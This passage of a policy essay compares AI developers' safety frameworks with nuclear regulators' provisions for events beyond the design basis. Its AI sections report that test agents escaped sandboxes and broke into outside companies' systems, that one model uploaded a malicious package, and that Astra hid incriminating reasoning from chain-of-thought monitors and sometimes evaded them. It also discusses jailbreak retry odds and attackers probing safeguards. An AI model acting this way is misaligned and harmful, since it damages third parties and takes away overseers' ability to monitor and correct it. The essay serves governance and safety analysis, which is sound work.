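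The company found another gap the same month. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, before it reached customers. The existing pre-release tests had not caught these failures. Staff paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

### Astra and the top tier

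Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, although a research model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared internal service on 19 July. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

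Under the cautious "cannot rule out" standard, a developer must show that a model is below the threshold. This can produce false alarms, but it allows developers to act early. In this case the alarm was correct, and on 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that tier.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The researchers were concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results show that Astra is above the threshold, but not how far above, because a perfect score gives only a minimum. OpenAI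 has no tier above Critical.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On a strict reading, the requirement to halt applied only once a model had reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI made that designation, it had already judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

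After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before the Critical designation.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from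 research to release, but the latest published edition of the Preparedness Framework appears to be from April 2025. If so, OpenAI released its first Critical model with safeguards that its main safety document does not describe.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and widen access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that this restriction also prevents some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and repair their own weaknesses.

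In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of ten attempts would get past them 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI relies on its other layers, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to stop requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

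Chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI had lacked in the July tests, also became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In Astra's defence, OpenAI cites simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a test modelled on the last breach does not show how Astra would behave in a worse one.

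### Tests with a live connection

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had found evidence of such breaches after OpenAI disclosed its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says it told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

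At OpenAI, agents had to defeat the isolation before they could do any harm, but at Anthropic the isolation was already missing, so even a much weaker model would have had the same connection. The Anthropic case is closer to the New Orleans floodwalls that broke with the water below their design level than to a wave coming over the top. Checking the test machines before each run might have closed the connection, but a better estimate of the model's ability would not have.

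The false description of the setting also weakened the models' own restraint. A model that refuses to attack real companies has less reason to refuse if its developer says that the targets are imaginary. One mistake could therefore remove both the barrier around a model and some of its restraint. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one reported by British government testers.

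Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). So many disclosures within a few weeks of OpenAI's suggest that companies find these incidents when they look for them, and that the public count is probably too low.

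### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of progress across models as well as the ability of any one model. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

An acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

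Doubling the rate of progress does not mean doubling the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a single year. If progress runs at f times the normal rate, then

yearly gain = 9ᶠ

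Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the overall rate of AI progress. If AI doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, their yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold. With computing power still growing threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress (f = 1.5). Doubling the overall rate would take an 81-fold gain, so algorithms would have to improve at triple their normal rate.

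In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted text, published a review of that part of the report on 5 November. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, because the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.2. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

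A difference that small is hard to detect. If errors in the estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that the true factor was above 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. When a threshold depends on the cause of an acceleration as well as its speed, people can agree on the speed and still dispute whether the threshold has been met.

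Anthropic then revised its public position twice in about two weeks, in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Zinner compares the versions:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
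| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version also dropped the sentence about current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. These statements are compatible with the prospectus because they concern one model, while the determination concerns the expected pace of progress.

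Acting on a forecast is right here because benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work behind them. A company that waits for the scores will recognise the acceleration too late to make decisions about that work. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Redactions by Anthropic prevented METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic says it redacted information that could help other developers move faster.

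By mid-November the determination had led to little visible change. Zinner found no separate announcement of it, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include the central logs of development work, ambitious security research, and outside review of its risk reports. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by leading states, could use its products or stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

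### Whether the frameworks worked

The assumptions failed in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

| Kind of failure | Case | What the developer assumed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability underestimated | Hugging Face breach | Agents could not leave their sandboxes or work together | Monitoring of the tests, and clear rules for stopping them |
| Setting misjudged | Anthropic's four incidents | The tests had no connection to real systems | Working isolation |
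| Top tier reached | Astra | There would be time to specify Critical safeguards before a model needed them | Safeguards written in advance, and a higher tier |
| Threshold hard to measure | Automated AI research | The company would recognise a doubling when it came | A timely measure that outsiders could check |

Supporters of the frameworks can reasonably point to Astra as a success. OpenAI tested the model, recognised the danger before release, slowed its work and strengthened its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical threshold, and had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own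 model because of cyber risk. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

The damage was also limited. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials and some internal data, far short of the deaths and economic losses that the frameworks are meant to prevent. But the damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and attackers with similar tools could choose a more harmful goal.

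OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does, because OpenAI acted on a preliminary result and accepted delays to its research. The two-week pause in training is weaker evidence, because OpenAI says it used the time to harden its training infrastructure after the breach. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but it also wrote that it had applied lessons from the breach to Astra. It is hard to know how well prepared OpenAI would have been on 7 August if its agents had not broken into another company a month earlier.

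The framework was most useful where it paired a threshold with an instruction. OpenAI had both on 7 August, and it restricted work on Astra within a day of its finding. On 27 June, its on-call staff received an alert about agents that had already gone beyond what their task allowed, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

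## What nuclear regulators require beyond the design basis

OpenAI had not specified safeguards for a Critical model when it first suspected that it had built one. American nuclear regulators also often acted late. For decades, they left certain events out of the design basis and wrote rules for them one at a time, after they had happened or nearly happened. After Fukushima, they told operators to plan for the loss of a plant's vital functions, whatever the cause.

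### One rule for each event

The first of these rules dealt with reactors that fail to shut down. In planning for upsets such as a turbine trip, designers assumed that control rods would enter the core and stop the chain reaction. American regulators had debated since about 1969 what would happen if the rods stayed out. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

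In June 1984 the NRC adopted section 50.62 of its regulations, which covers a reactor's failure to shut down automatically when it should. The rule required specific extra equipment instead of making the failure a full design-basis accident. Pressurised-water reactors needed a separate system to trip the turbine and start the backup water supply to the steam generators. Boiling-water reactors needed a second way to insert the control rods, a system to inject boron (which absorbs neutrons), and an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core.

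The new equipment had to differ from the normal shutdown system, because a copy would share its defects. Suppose each of 100 reactors needs a rapid shutdown five times a year, and the normal system fails once in 100,000 attempts. A reactor will then fail to shut down about once every 200 years. If a different system works 99 times out of 100 when the first one fails, the interval becomes 20,000 years. But if the second system has the same faulty part, the interval may still be 200 years.

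In June 1988 the NRC adopted section 50.63 on station blackouts. It required each plant to withstand a blackout for a set time and then recover. The time depended on the number and reliability of the plant's emergency generators, how often it was likely to lose grid power, and how long it would probably take to restore it. Most American plants had to cope for four or eight hours. The rule therefore still relied on a forecast that power would be restored within that time.

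In response to the attacks of September 2001, the NRC issued an order in February 2002. One section, known as B.5.b, required operators to prepare for explosions or fires that destroy large areas of a plant, and the NRC made this requirement permanent in 2009. The eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* now requires plans to fight the fire, limit damage to the fuel and minimise the release of radioactive material, but it does not require operators to predict which part of the plant will burn.

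A separate 2009 rule required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner hitting the reactor. In December 2025 the NRC proposed letting that rule expire, according to *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body.

### Planning for lost functions

In July 2011 an NRC task force on Fukushima reported that American plants posed no imminent risk and made 12 recommendations. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) recounts that the task force also concluded that explicit requirements for beyond-design-basis events would strengthen defence in depth. On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current. A second order required reliable instruments to show the water level in spent-fuel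 pools.

The industry's method for meeting the first order is called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases:

1. Operators use installed equipment that does not need alternating current, such as pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. They switch off less important electrical loads to make the batteries last longer.
2. Crews bring portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables from storage on the site and connect them to fittings that the plant installed in advance. A site generally keeps one more set than it has reactors, so a two-reactor site has three.
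3. Larger equipment arrives from one of two national centres, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. The centres aim to deliver it within 24 hours of a request, and it has to sustain the plant for as long as necessary.

Each phase has to last until the next one is ready. If the batteries last eight hours and a crew needs ten to connect a generator, the plan fails. Engineers therefore calculated how long each plant could go without each important action. All the operators then checked that their staff could act in time, for example through timed drills in control-room simulators and walkthroughs of the work outside, as the NRC describes.

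The plans start from a damaged plant without specifying the cause. Under the eCFR text, operators must assume that the plant has lost all alternating current and its normal access to the "ultimate heat sink", the river, lake or sea that takes away its heat. They must be able to maintain or restore three functions across the site: cooling the reactor core, cooling the spent fuel and preserving the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. A tsunami, an ice storm or an unforeseen failure can leave a plant in this condition, and the crew would need much the same pumps and generators in each case.

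The NRC did not need to settle how often solar storms occur before requiring plants to plan for a long loss of power. Thomas Popik, a member of the public, petitioned the agency to make plants keep their spent fuel cool if a solar storm knocked out the grid for a long time. The NRC answered that its new rule already covered part of the problem, because operators had to plan for such a loss and arrange outside help.

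But the planners still had to choose how much damage to assume. Several commenters on the proposed rule wanted plants to assume that the batteries had failed too, as some did at Fukushima. Others, in line with the industry's guidance, wanted plants to assume that the batteries still worked. As a compromise, the NRC's guidance assumes working batteries in the main calculations but also requires operators to have a fallback in case the batteries fail. Workers would then start steam-driven pumps by hand and use portable meters to read instruments at points that do not depend on the plant's damaged electrical equipment.

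The equipment also has to survive. The eCFR text requires operators to protect it "reasonably" against natural hazards as large as those assumed in the design basis. A plant could therefore keep its pumps for a beyond-design-basis flood in a building that only has to withstand the design-basis flood. Suppose that in ten long blackouts, six have causes that don't damage the portable equipment and four come from floods above the design level, which ruin it half the time. If crews with working equipment succeed nine times out of ten, they save the plant 7.2 times in ten on average (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.9). If moving the equipment uphill lets it survive every flood, they save the plant nine times. That cuts the failures from 2.8 to 1, far more than most extra training could.

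### Raising the load until something fails

The IAEA's requirements for new plants, published in 2012 and revised in 2016, went further by introducing "design extension conditions". These are accidents that are worse than design-basis accidents but that designers must still consider. Some involve several failures without serious damage to the fuel, and others involve a melting core. Designers have to keep radioactive releases within acceptable limits in both cases.

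The main difference from FLEX is timing. An American operator with a forty-year-old reactor has to find places to attach a hose, while the designer of a new one can put in a separate cooling system or a structure to catch molten fuel. Since 2016 the IAEA has also required designers to leave adequate margin against natural hazards larger than the design basis, at least for the equipment that would be the last defence against an early or large release. (The IAEA expects designers to "practically eliminate" some outcomes altogether.)

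Existing plants cannot be redesigned from scratch, so European governments looked for their weak points. In the "stress tests" that began in June 2011, operators analysed what would happen to each plant as an earthquake or flood grew beyond the design basis. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The tests were paper studies, with some site visits.

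For a flood, an engineer might start at a design level of five metres and raise the water in small steps:

| Water level | What fails | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | Nothing | All cooling systems |
| 5.6 m | The access road | All cooling systems, but no deliveries |
| 6.0 m | The seawater pumps | Emergency power and a backup supply of water |
| 6.1 m | The electrical switchgear | Batteries for a few hours |

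In this invented example, the cliff edge lies between 6.0 and 6.1 metres. The owner may not be able to afford a wall a metre higher, but could fit a watertight door to the switchgear room. The door makes sense even if nobody agrees on how often the water reaches six metres. A calculation that only confirmed the plant was safe at 5.0 metres would not have shown the need for it.

The European tests also assumed the loss of safety functions directly, regardless of probability. Operators considered a plant that lost the grid, then its main generators, then its backups, and separately one that lost its heat sink. For each case they calculated the time left before the fuel was damaged. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that operators of four reactors in two countries would have less than an hour to restore safety functions, which an average of all European reactors would not have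 shown.

The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion for the 132 reactors then operating in the European Union. The tests had no pass mark, and national regulators decided which improvements to require. The tests did not cover terrorism, which governments discussed separately.

France responded with some of the most demanding requirements. In June 2012 its nuclear regulator, then called ASN, told EDF to give every plant a "hardened core", a limited set of equipment and arrangements that must keep working in extreme conditions. Its purpose is to prevent a severe accident or limit its progress, avoid a massive radioactive release, and let staff manage the emergency. It includes an extra diesel generator for each reactor. ASN later required the hardened core to withstand an earthquake at least 50 per cent stronger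 than the one in the plant's existing safety case, and at least as strong as one expected once in 20,000 years.

A plant with a hardened core can therefore lose most of its systems in an earthquake beyond the design basis, but the few in the core should survive. The American rule has no matching requirement, since it lets operators protect their portable equipment only to the design-basis level. EDF also set up a rapid-response force of about 300 people at four regional bases. The force can bring pumps, generators and trained staff to any French plant within 24 hours, and the staff can relieve an exhausted crew. The American centres send mainly equipment.

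### A looser standard of proof

Regulators accept weaker evidence for events beyond the design basis. Within the design basis, analysts assume unfavourable conditions and generally count only equipment that meets strict nuclear standards. They also assume the worst single additional failure. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a more realistic analysis for events beyond the design basis. Analysts could count everything the event itself had not disabled, as long as they examined the main uncertainties and looked for cliff-edge effects.

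| | Within the design basis | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Deliberately unfavourable | Realistic, with attention to uncertainty |
| Equipment that analysts count on | Nuclear-grade equipment, minus the worst single failure | Whatever the event has not disabled |
| Proof that equipment will work | Quality assurance and tests under accident conditions | Enough capacity, and "reasonable" protection |

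The NRC sets requirements for equipment according to the job it is doing. It strictly regulates a safety pump's role in a design-basis accident, but places fewer requirements on the same pump's role in a longer emergency.

There are good reasons besides saving money to use realistic assumptions beyond the design basis. Pessimistic assumptions can lead to the wrong instructions for operators. If analysts assume that a steam-driven pump will run only for the time stated in its specification, a crew might abandon a pump that could run for days, as one at Fukushima did. Analysts would also never finish if they had to meet design-basis standards of proof for every combination of failures.

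A best estimate can also mislead. Suppose the best estimate is that fuel damage begins after 10 hours, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours. A crew that needs 9.5 hours to connect its pump would be too late in about 40 per cent of cases, even though 9.5 hours is within the best estimate. A crew that needs six hours would be too late in about 2 per cent. The NRC's condition about uncertainties matters because realistic estimates are only safe to use if the analyst also states how wrong they may be.

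In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of reactor rules that includes a section titled *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR). A future plant can therefore have explicit criteria for such events from the start. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 for the final version of the July proposal, later than the NRC's own estimate in August.

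### What the measures achieve

The best numbers come from a 2003 review in which the NRC estimated that its 1988 blackout rule had reduced the average yearly chance of core damage from a blackout by about 3.2 in 100,000 per reactor, slightly more than the 2.6 in 100,000 it had expected. Across 100 reactors, that would prevent one core-damage accident about every 300 years. The estimate comes from a kind of probabilistic analysis that has understated risks in the past, so the finding that the rule reduced risk is more credible than the exact size of the reduction.

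The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* of 2012 simulated severe accidents at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. It simulated each accident with and without emergency measures, which included portable equipment that operators had bought after 2001. In a simulated long blackout at Peach Bottom without these measures, fuel damage began after about 10 hours and radioactive material escaped after about 20. Successful use of the measures either prevented core damage or delayed or reduced the release.

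The study's result applies only if the crew succeeds, and the study did not calculate how often a frightened crew would manage the work in the dark, with debris on the roads. The timed walkthroughs for FLEX provide some evidence, since they showed that staff could finish the tasks within the calculated limits. But walkthroughs happen on an intact site, and the participants know which procedure they are about to follow.

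### The vote of January 2019

In November 2015, the NRC proposed turning its post-Fukushima orders into a permanent rule. By then American operators were recalculating their flood and earthquake hazards with modern data and methods, and at some plants the new figures exceeded the old design basis. The proposal would have required FLEX plans to work under the re-evaluated hazards. It would also have set requirements for drills, staffing, communications and a clear chain of command. The NRC staff's 2016 draft of the final rule would have required an "integrated response capability" that joined the new plans to the plant's existing emergency procedures.

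On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two for a much narrower rule. ExchangeMonitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the vote followed party lines. Republicans Kristine Svinicki, David Wright and Annie Caputo supported the rule and regarded it as effectively ending nearly eight years of work. Democrats Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns objected that it left out key elements, including the requirement to use the newer flood and earthquake data.

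According to the NRC, the majority started from Criterion 2, which requires plants to be designed for the worst recorded hazard plus a margin. The agency held that adequate protection does not require existing plants to go beyond the levels they had established under that criterion. It noted that modern methods for calculating floods contain cautious assumptions, so a higher result does not necessarily mean the old one was unsafe. The NRC could order more protection at individual plants that needed it, and a separate review of the new figures was nearly complete.

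This is a reasonable argument against ordering 60 sites to rebuild their walls, but a weaker one about where to keep the emergency pumps. The NRC justified its 2012 order by citing uncertainty about extreme events and the possibility that nature would exceed the design basis. If that possibility was serious enough to require the pumps, it is odd to assume that flooding at the pump store will not exceed the design level. The dissenting commissioners had the stronger argument here. Equipment from Memphis or Phoenix would partly make up for a flooded store, but it might arrive a day later.

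The NRC also dropped the requirement for drills, moving it back into guidance, which sets an interval of eight years. It expected operators to maintain several other measures voluntarily, including software for estimating radiation doses when more than one reactor or fuel pool is leaking. All the operating plants had already installed the software, so the immediate loss was small, but inspectors have less power to object if an operator lets a voluntary measure lapse.

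### What a new requirement must be worth

The commissioners removed most of these provisions because of the NRC's backfit rule, which limits new demands on existing plants. The agency can impose a requirement without weighing its cost if the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public. Otherwise it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. The NRC justified its 2012 order on portable equipment as necessary for adequate protection. In 2019 it decided that the remaining provisions met neither standard.

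Such a test protects operators from having to make endless small improvements, but it also tends to reject measures against very rare accidents. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a calculated chance of one in a million per year. Over a plant's remaining 20 years, preventing it is worth $10 billion × 0.000001 × 20, or $200,000, so the test would reject an improvement that costs $5 million. If the calculation has missed something and the true chance is one in 10,000 per year, prevention is worth $20 million, four times the cost of the improvement. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check against experience.

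In 2012, for example, NRC staff recommended adding filters for radioactive steam to the vents of about 30 American reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima or of a related type. The staff calculated that the filters' costs would exceed their monetary benefits, but argued that they would add a valuable layer of defence. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in June 2013 without requiring filters, and in 2015 they dropped the plan for a filter rule.

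Earlier improvements also make later ones look less valuable. The NRC rejected the dose-assessment requirement partly because the portable equipment had already made accidents at several reactors less likely. That reasoning is correct if the equipment works as expected, but the requirement was meant partly for occasions when it does not.

By 2019 the rule added little cost because operators had already bought the equipment. The NRC estimated about $110,000 per site and $7.2 million in total, mostly for checking existing programmes against the new text. These figures exclude what the industry had spent complying with the original orders. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed changing how it sets new requirements for existing plants, so the test may soon change.

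### Portable pumps and low walls

One worry is that a company with pumps on trailers can argue that it no longer needs a higher flood wall. The NRC's handling of the new flood estimates gives this worry some basis. From 2015 it tied the estimates to the FLEX plans, and the commissioners told their staff to assess floods more realistically. A plant whose new estimate exceeded its design basis could often adapt its FLEX strategy without rebuilding its permanent defences.

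Suppose water comes over a plant's flood wall once in 1,000 years, and a crew with portable pumps then fails one time in ten. The plant will suffer a serious accident once in 10,000 years. Raising the wall so that water comes over it only once in 10,000 years would achieve the same without pumps. With the higher wall and the pumps, a serious accident would happen once in 100,000 years, if the bigger flood did not make the crew's work harder. An owner who keeps the low wall because the plant has pumps gives up that tenfold gain.

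Portable equipment still has advantages over a wall. Operators can buy it within months, and it helps in a fire or a grid failure as well as a flood. France required both kinds of protection, a permanent hardened core and a rapid-response force. In the United States, operators have asked the NRC to count portable equipment in the risk calculations that support other licensing decisions, such as how long a safety system may be out of service for repairs. The NRC has agreed in some cases, so equipment that operators bought as extra protection can now help to justify less protection elsewhere.

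## Whether the comparison with nuclear safety holds for AI

An AI developer has no use for a portable pump. It could still borrow the reasoning that led nuclear regulators to require one, which has four premises:

1. AI developers size their safeguards to a planned worst case.
2. In other fields, events have often exceeded the planned worst case for general reasons, including short records, shared causes of failure, mistaken calculations and owners who bear only part of the harm.
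3. Those reasons apply to AI as well.
4. Provisions for an exceedance reduce harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, safety frameworks should contain such provisions. A simple test of acceptable cost is whether

(yearly chance of an exceedance) × (harm it would do) × (share of that harm the provision prevents) > yearly cost

If an event beyond the planned worst case has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion of harm, a provision that prevents a fifth of that harm is worth up to $20 million a year. A single difference between reactors and AI models can both raise and lower this value. For example, attackers who adapt make such an event more likely, but they may also learn to get round the provision.

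*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about arms races and treaties. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect, partly under private control and developing quickly in uncertain directions. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, since it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The four premises need only a limited similarity, like that between a levee and a reactor, which have little in common but can both fail from a shared cause.

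### Limits that nobody wrote down

A critic could say that AI frameworks have no planned worst case for events to exceed, because developers mostly publish triggers. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who specialise in the safety of critical software, describe a design-basis event as a justified worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami, that bounds an endless number of possible events. They think the method could bring some order to AI safety, but doubt that anyone could easily list enough events, because AI hazards vary in so many ways. To them, the companies' commitments at the Seoul summit seem to assume hostile surroundings, very hazardous uses and catastrophic results, with no explanation of how those cases were chosen.

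An AI developer has a worst case, though it may be vague. Classifiers that stop one kind of attacker will fail against a strong enough one, whether or not the developer has worked out how strong that attacker must be.

The wording of the frameworks also suggests that developers plan for the dangers they can foresee. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. The three wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views are their own. OpenAI had promised to test a "worst known case", and Google DeepMind had derived its thresholds from the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. The paper compares planning for AI's dangers to crossing a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines that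 a detector finds, improves the detector, and allows for mines that it still misses. The paper found that the frameworks did best at avoiding the dangers they had identified and barely attempted to allow for those they had missed.

Their clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the subject well enough. Poor understanding is a good reason to be uncertain about a risk, but the risk could still be substantial.

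Part of this critique is out of date. OpenAI now treats test results as lower bounds, and Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. But developers still need a plan for when their tests miss something, even if they admit that this may happen.

### Cases chosen after the disaster

Fukushima and New Orleans are famous because their defences failed. Levees that are high enough do not prompt official inquiries, so a collection of disasters cannot show how often planned worst cases prove too low. This is a fair objection to the word "often". The argument can still hold without an exact rate, because any planner, including one whose wall has held so far, may face an event that exceeds the historical record or may have miscalculated.

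Aviation has a good safety record, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to check that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to the requirements themselves, which did not properly provide for something that could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give no figures for this sweeping claim, but they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If the claim is roughly right, people who understand a machine very well can still fail to plan for an important hazard.

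### Hazards that are harder to predict

Reactor safety depends on physics that engineers understood before building the plant, so they can calculate how it would respond to a limited list of accidents. Touzet and colleagues call this method unworkable for advanced AI. A general-purpose model has too many possible behaviours to list, it may find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test a disaster such as losing control of it.

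An analyst also cannot calculate a model's risk by adding up the risks of its parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid, where engineers can combine the failure rates of generators, lines and transformers. A neural network does not divide into parts like these, and further training can change its behaviour after the assessment. Developers therefore depend on tests, which can miss some of a model's capabilities.

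This difference strengthens the case for provisions, because developers have less reason to trust their planned worst case, but it also makes good provisions harder to design. A nuclear engineer can calculate the water level that would flood the switchgear, but an AI developer has no equations for locating the cliff edge in its own case. Monitoring something simpler than the model may partly solve this problem. Reactor operators keep a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, within safe ranges rather than tracking every event in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which a separate "guard" checks what the model does and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

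Attackers make prediction harder still because, unlike the sea, they search for the weakest point in a defence. Suppose a system's defences block 99 of 100 possible routes of attack. An attacker who picks one route at random gets in 1 per cent of the time, but one who can keep trying different routes will eventually get in. Collman and colleagues make the same point about covering 99 per cent of a threat surface.

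Nuclear security also deals with intelligent attackers, so the difference from AI is partly one of degree. But someone who finds a jailbreak can pass it to thousands of strangers, which a gang that finds a weak fence at one reactor cannot do. A capable model may also search for gaps in the safeguards itself. Adaptive attackers therefore strengthen the case for having backup provisions but weaken the case for any fixed one, since an attacker who knows about it can plan around it.

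AI developers have far less history to draw on than TEPCO, which had about 400 years of tsunami data for its area and still missed the relevant wave. Developers have been writing safety frameworks for about three years. Under the record rule, even if the hazard were not growing, the next three years would have an even chance of bringing an incident worse than any in the last three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

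Missing data strengthens the case for planning around lost functions, as American reactor operators do, because such a plan does not require knowing how often each cause occurs. But not knowing this makes it harder to persuade anyone to pay for the plan. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much would be enough, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

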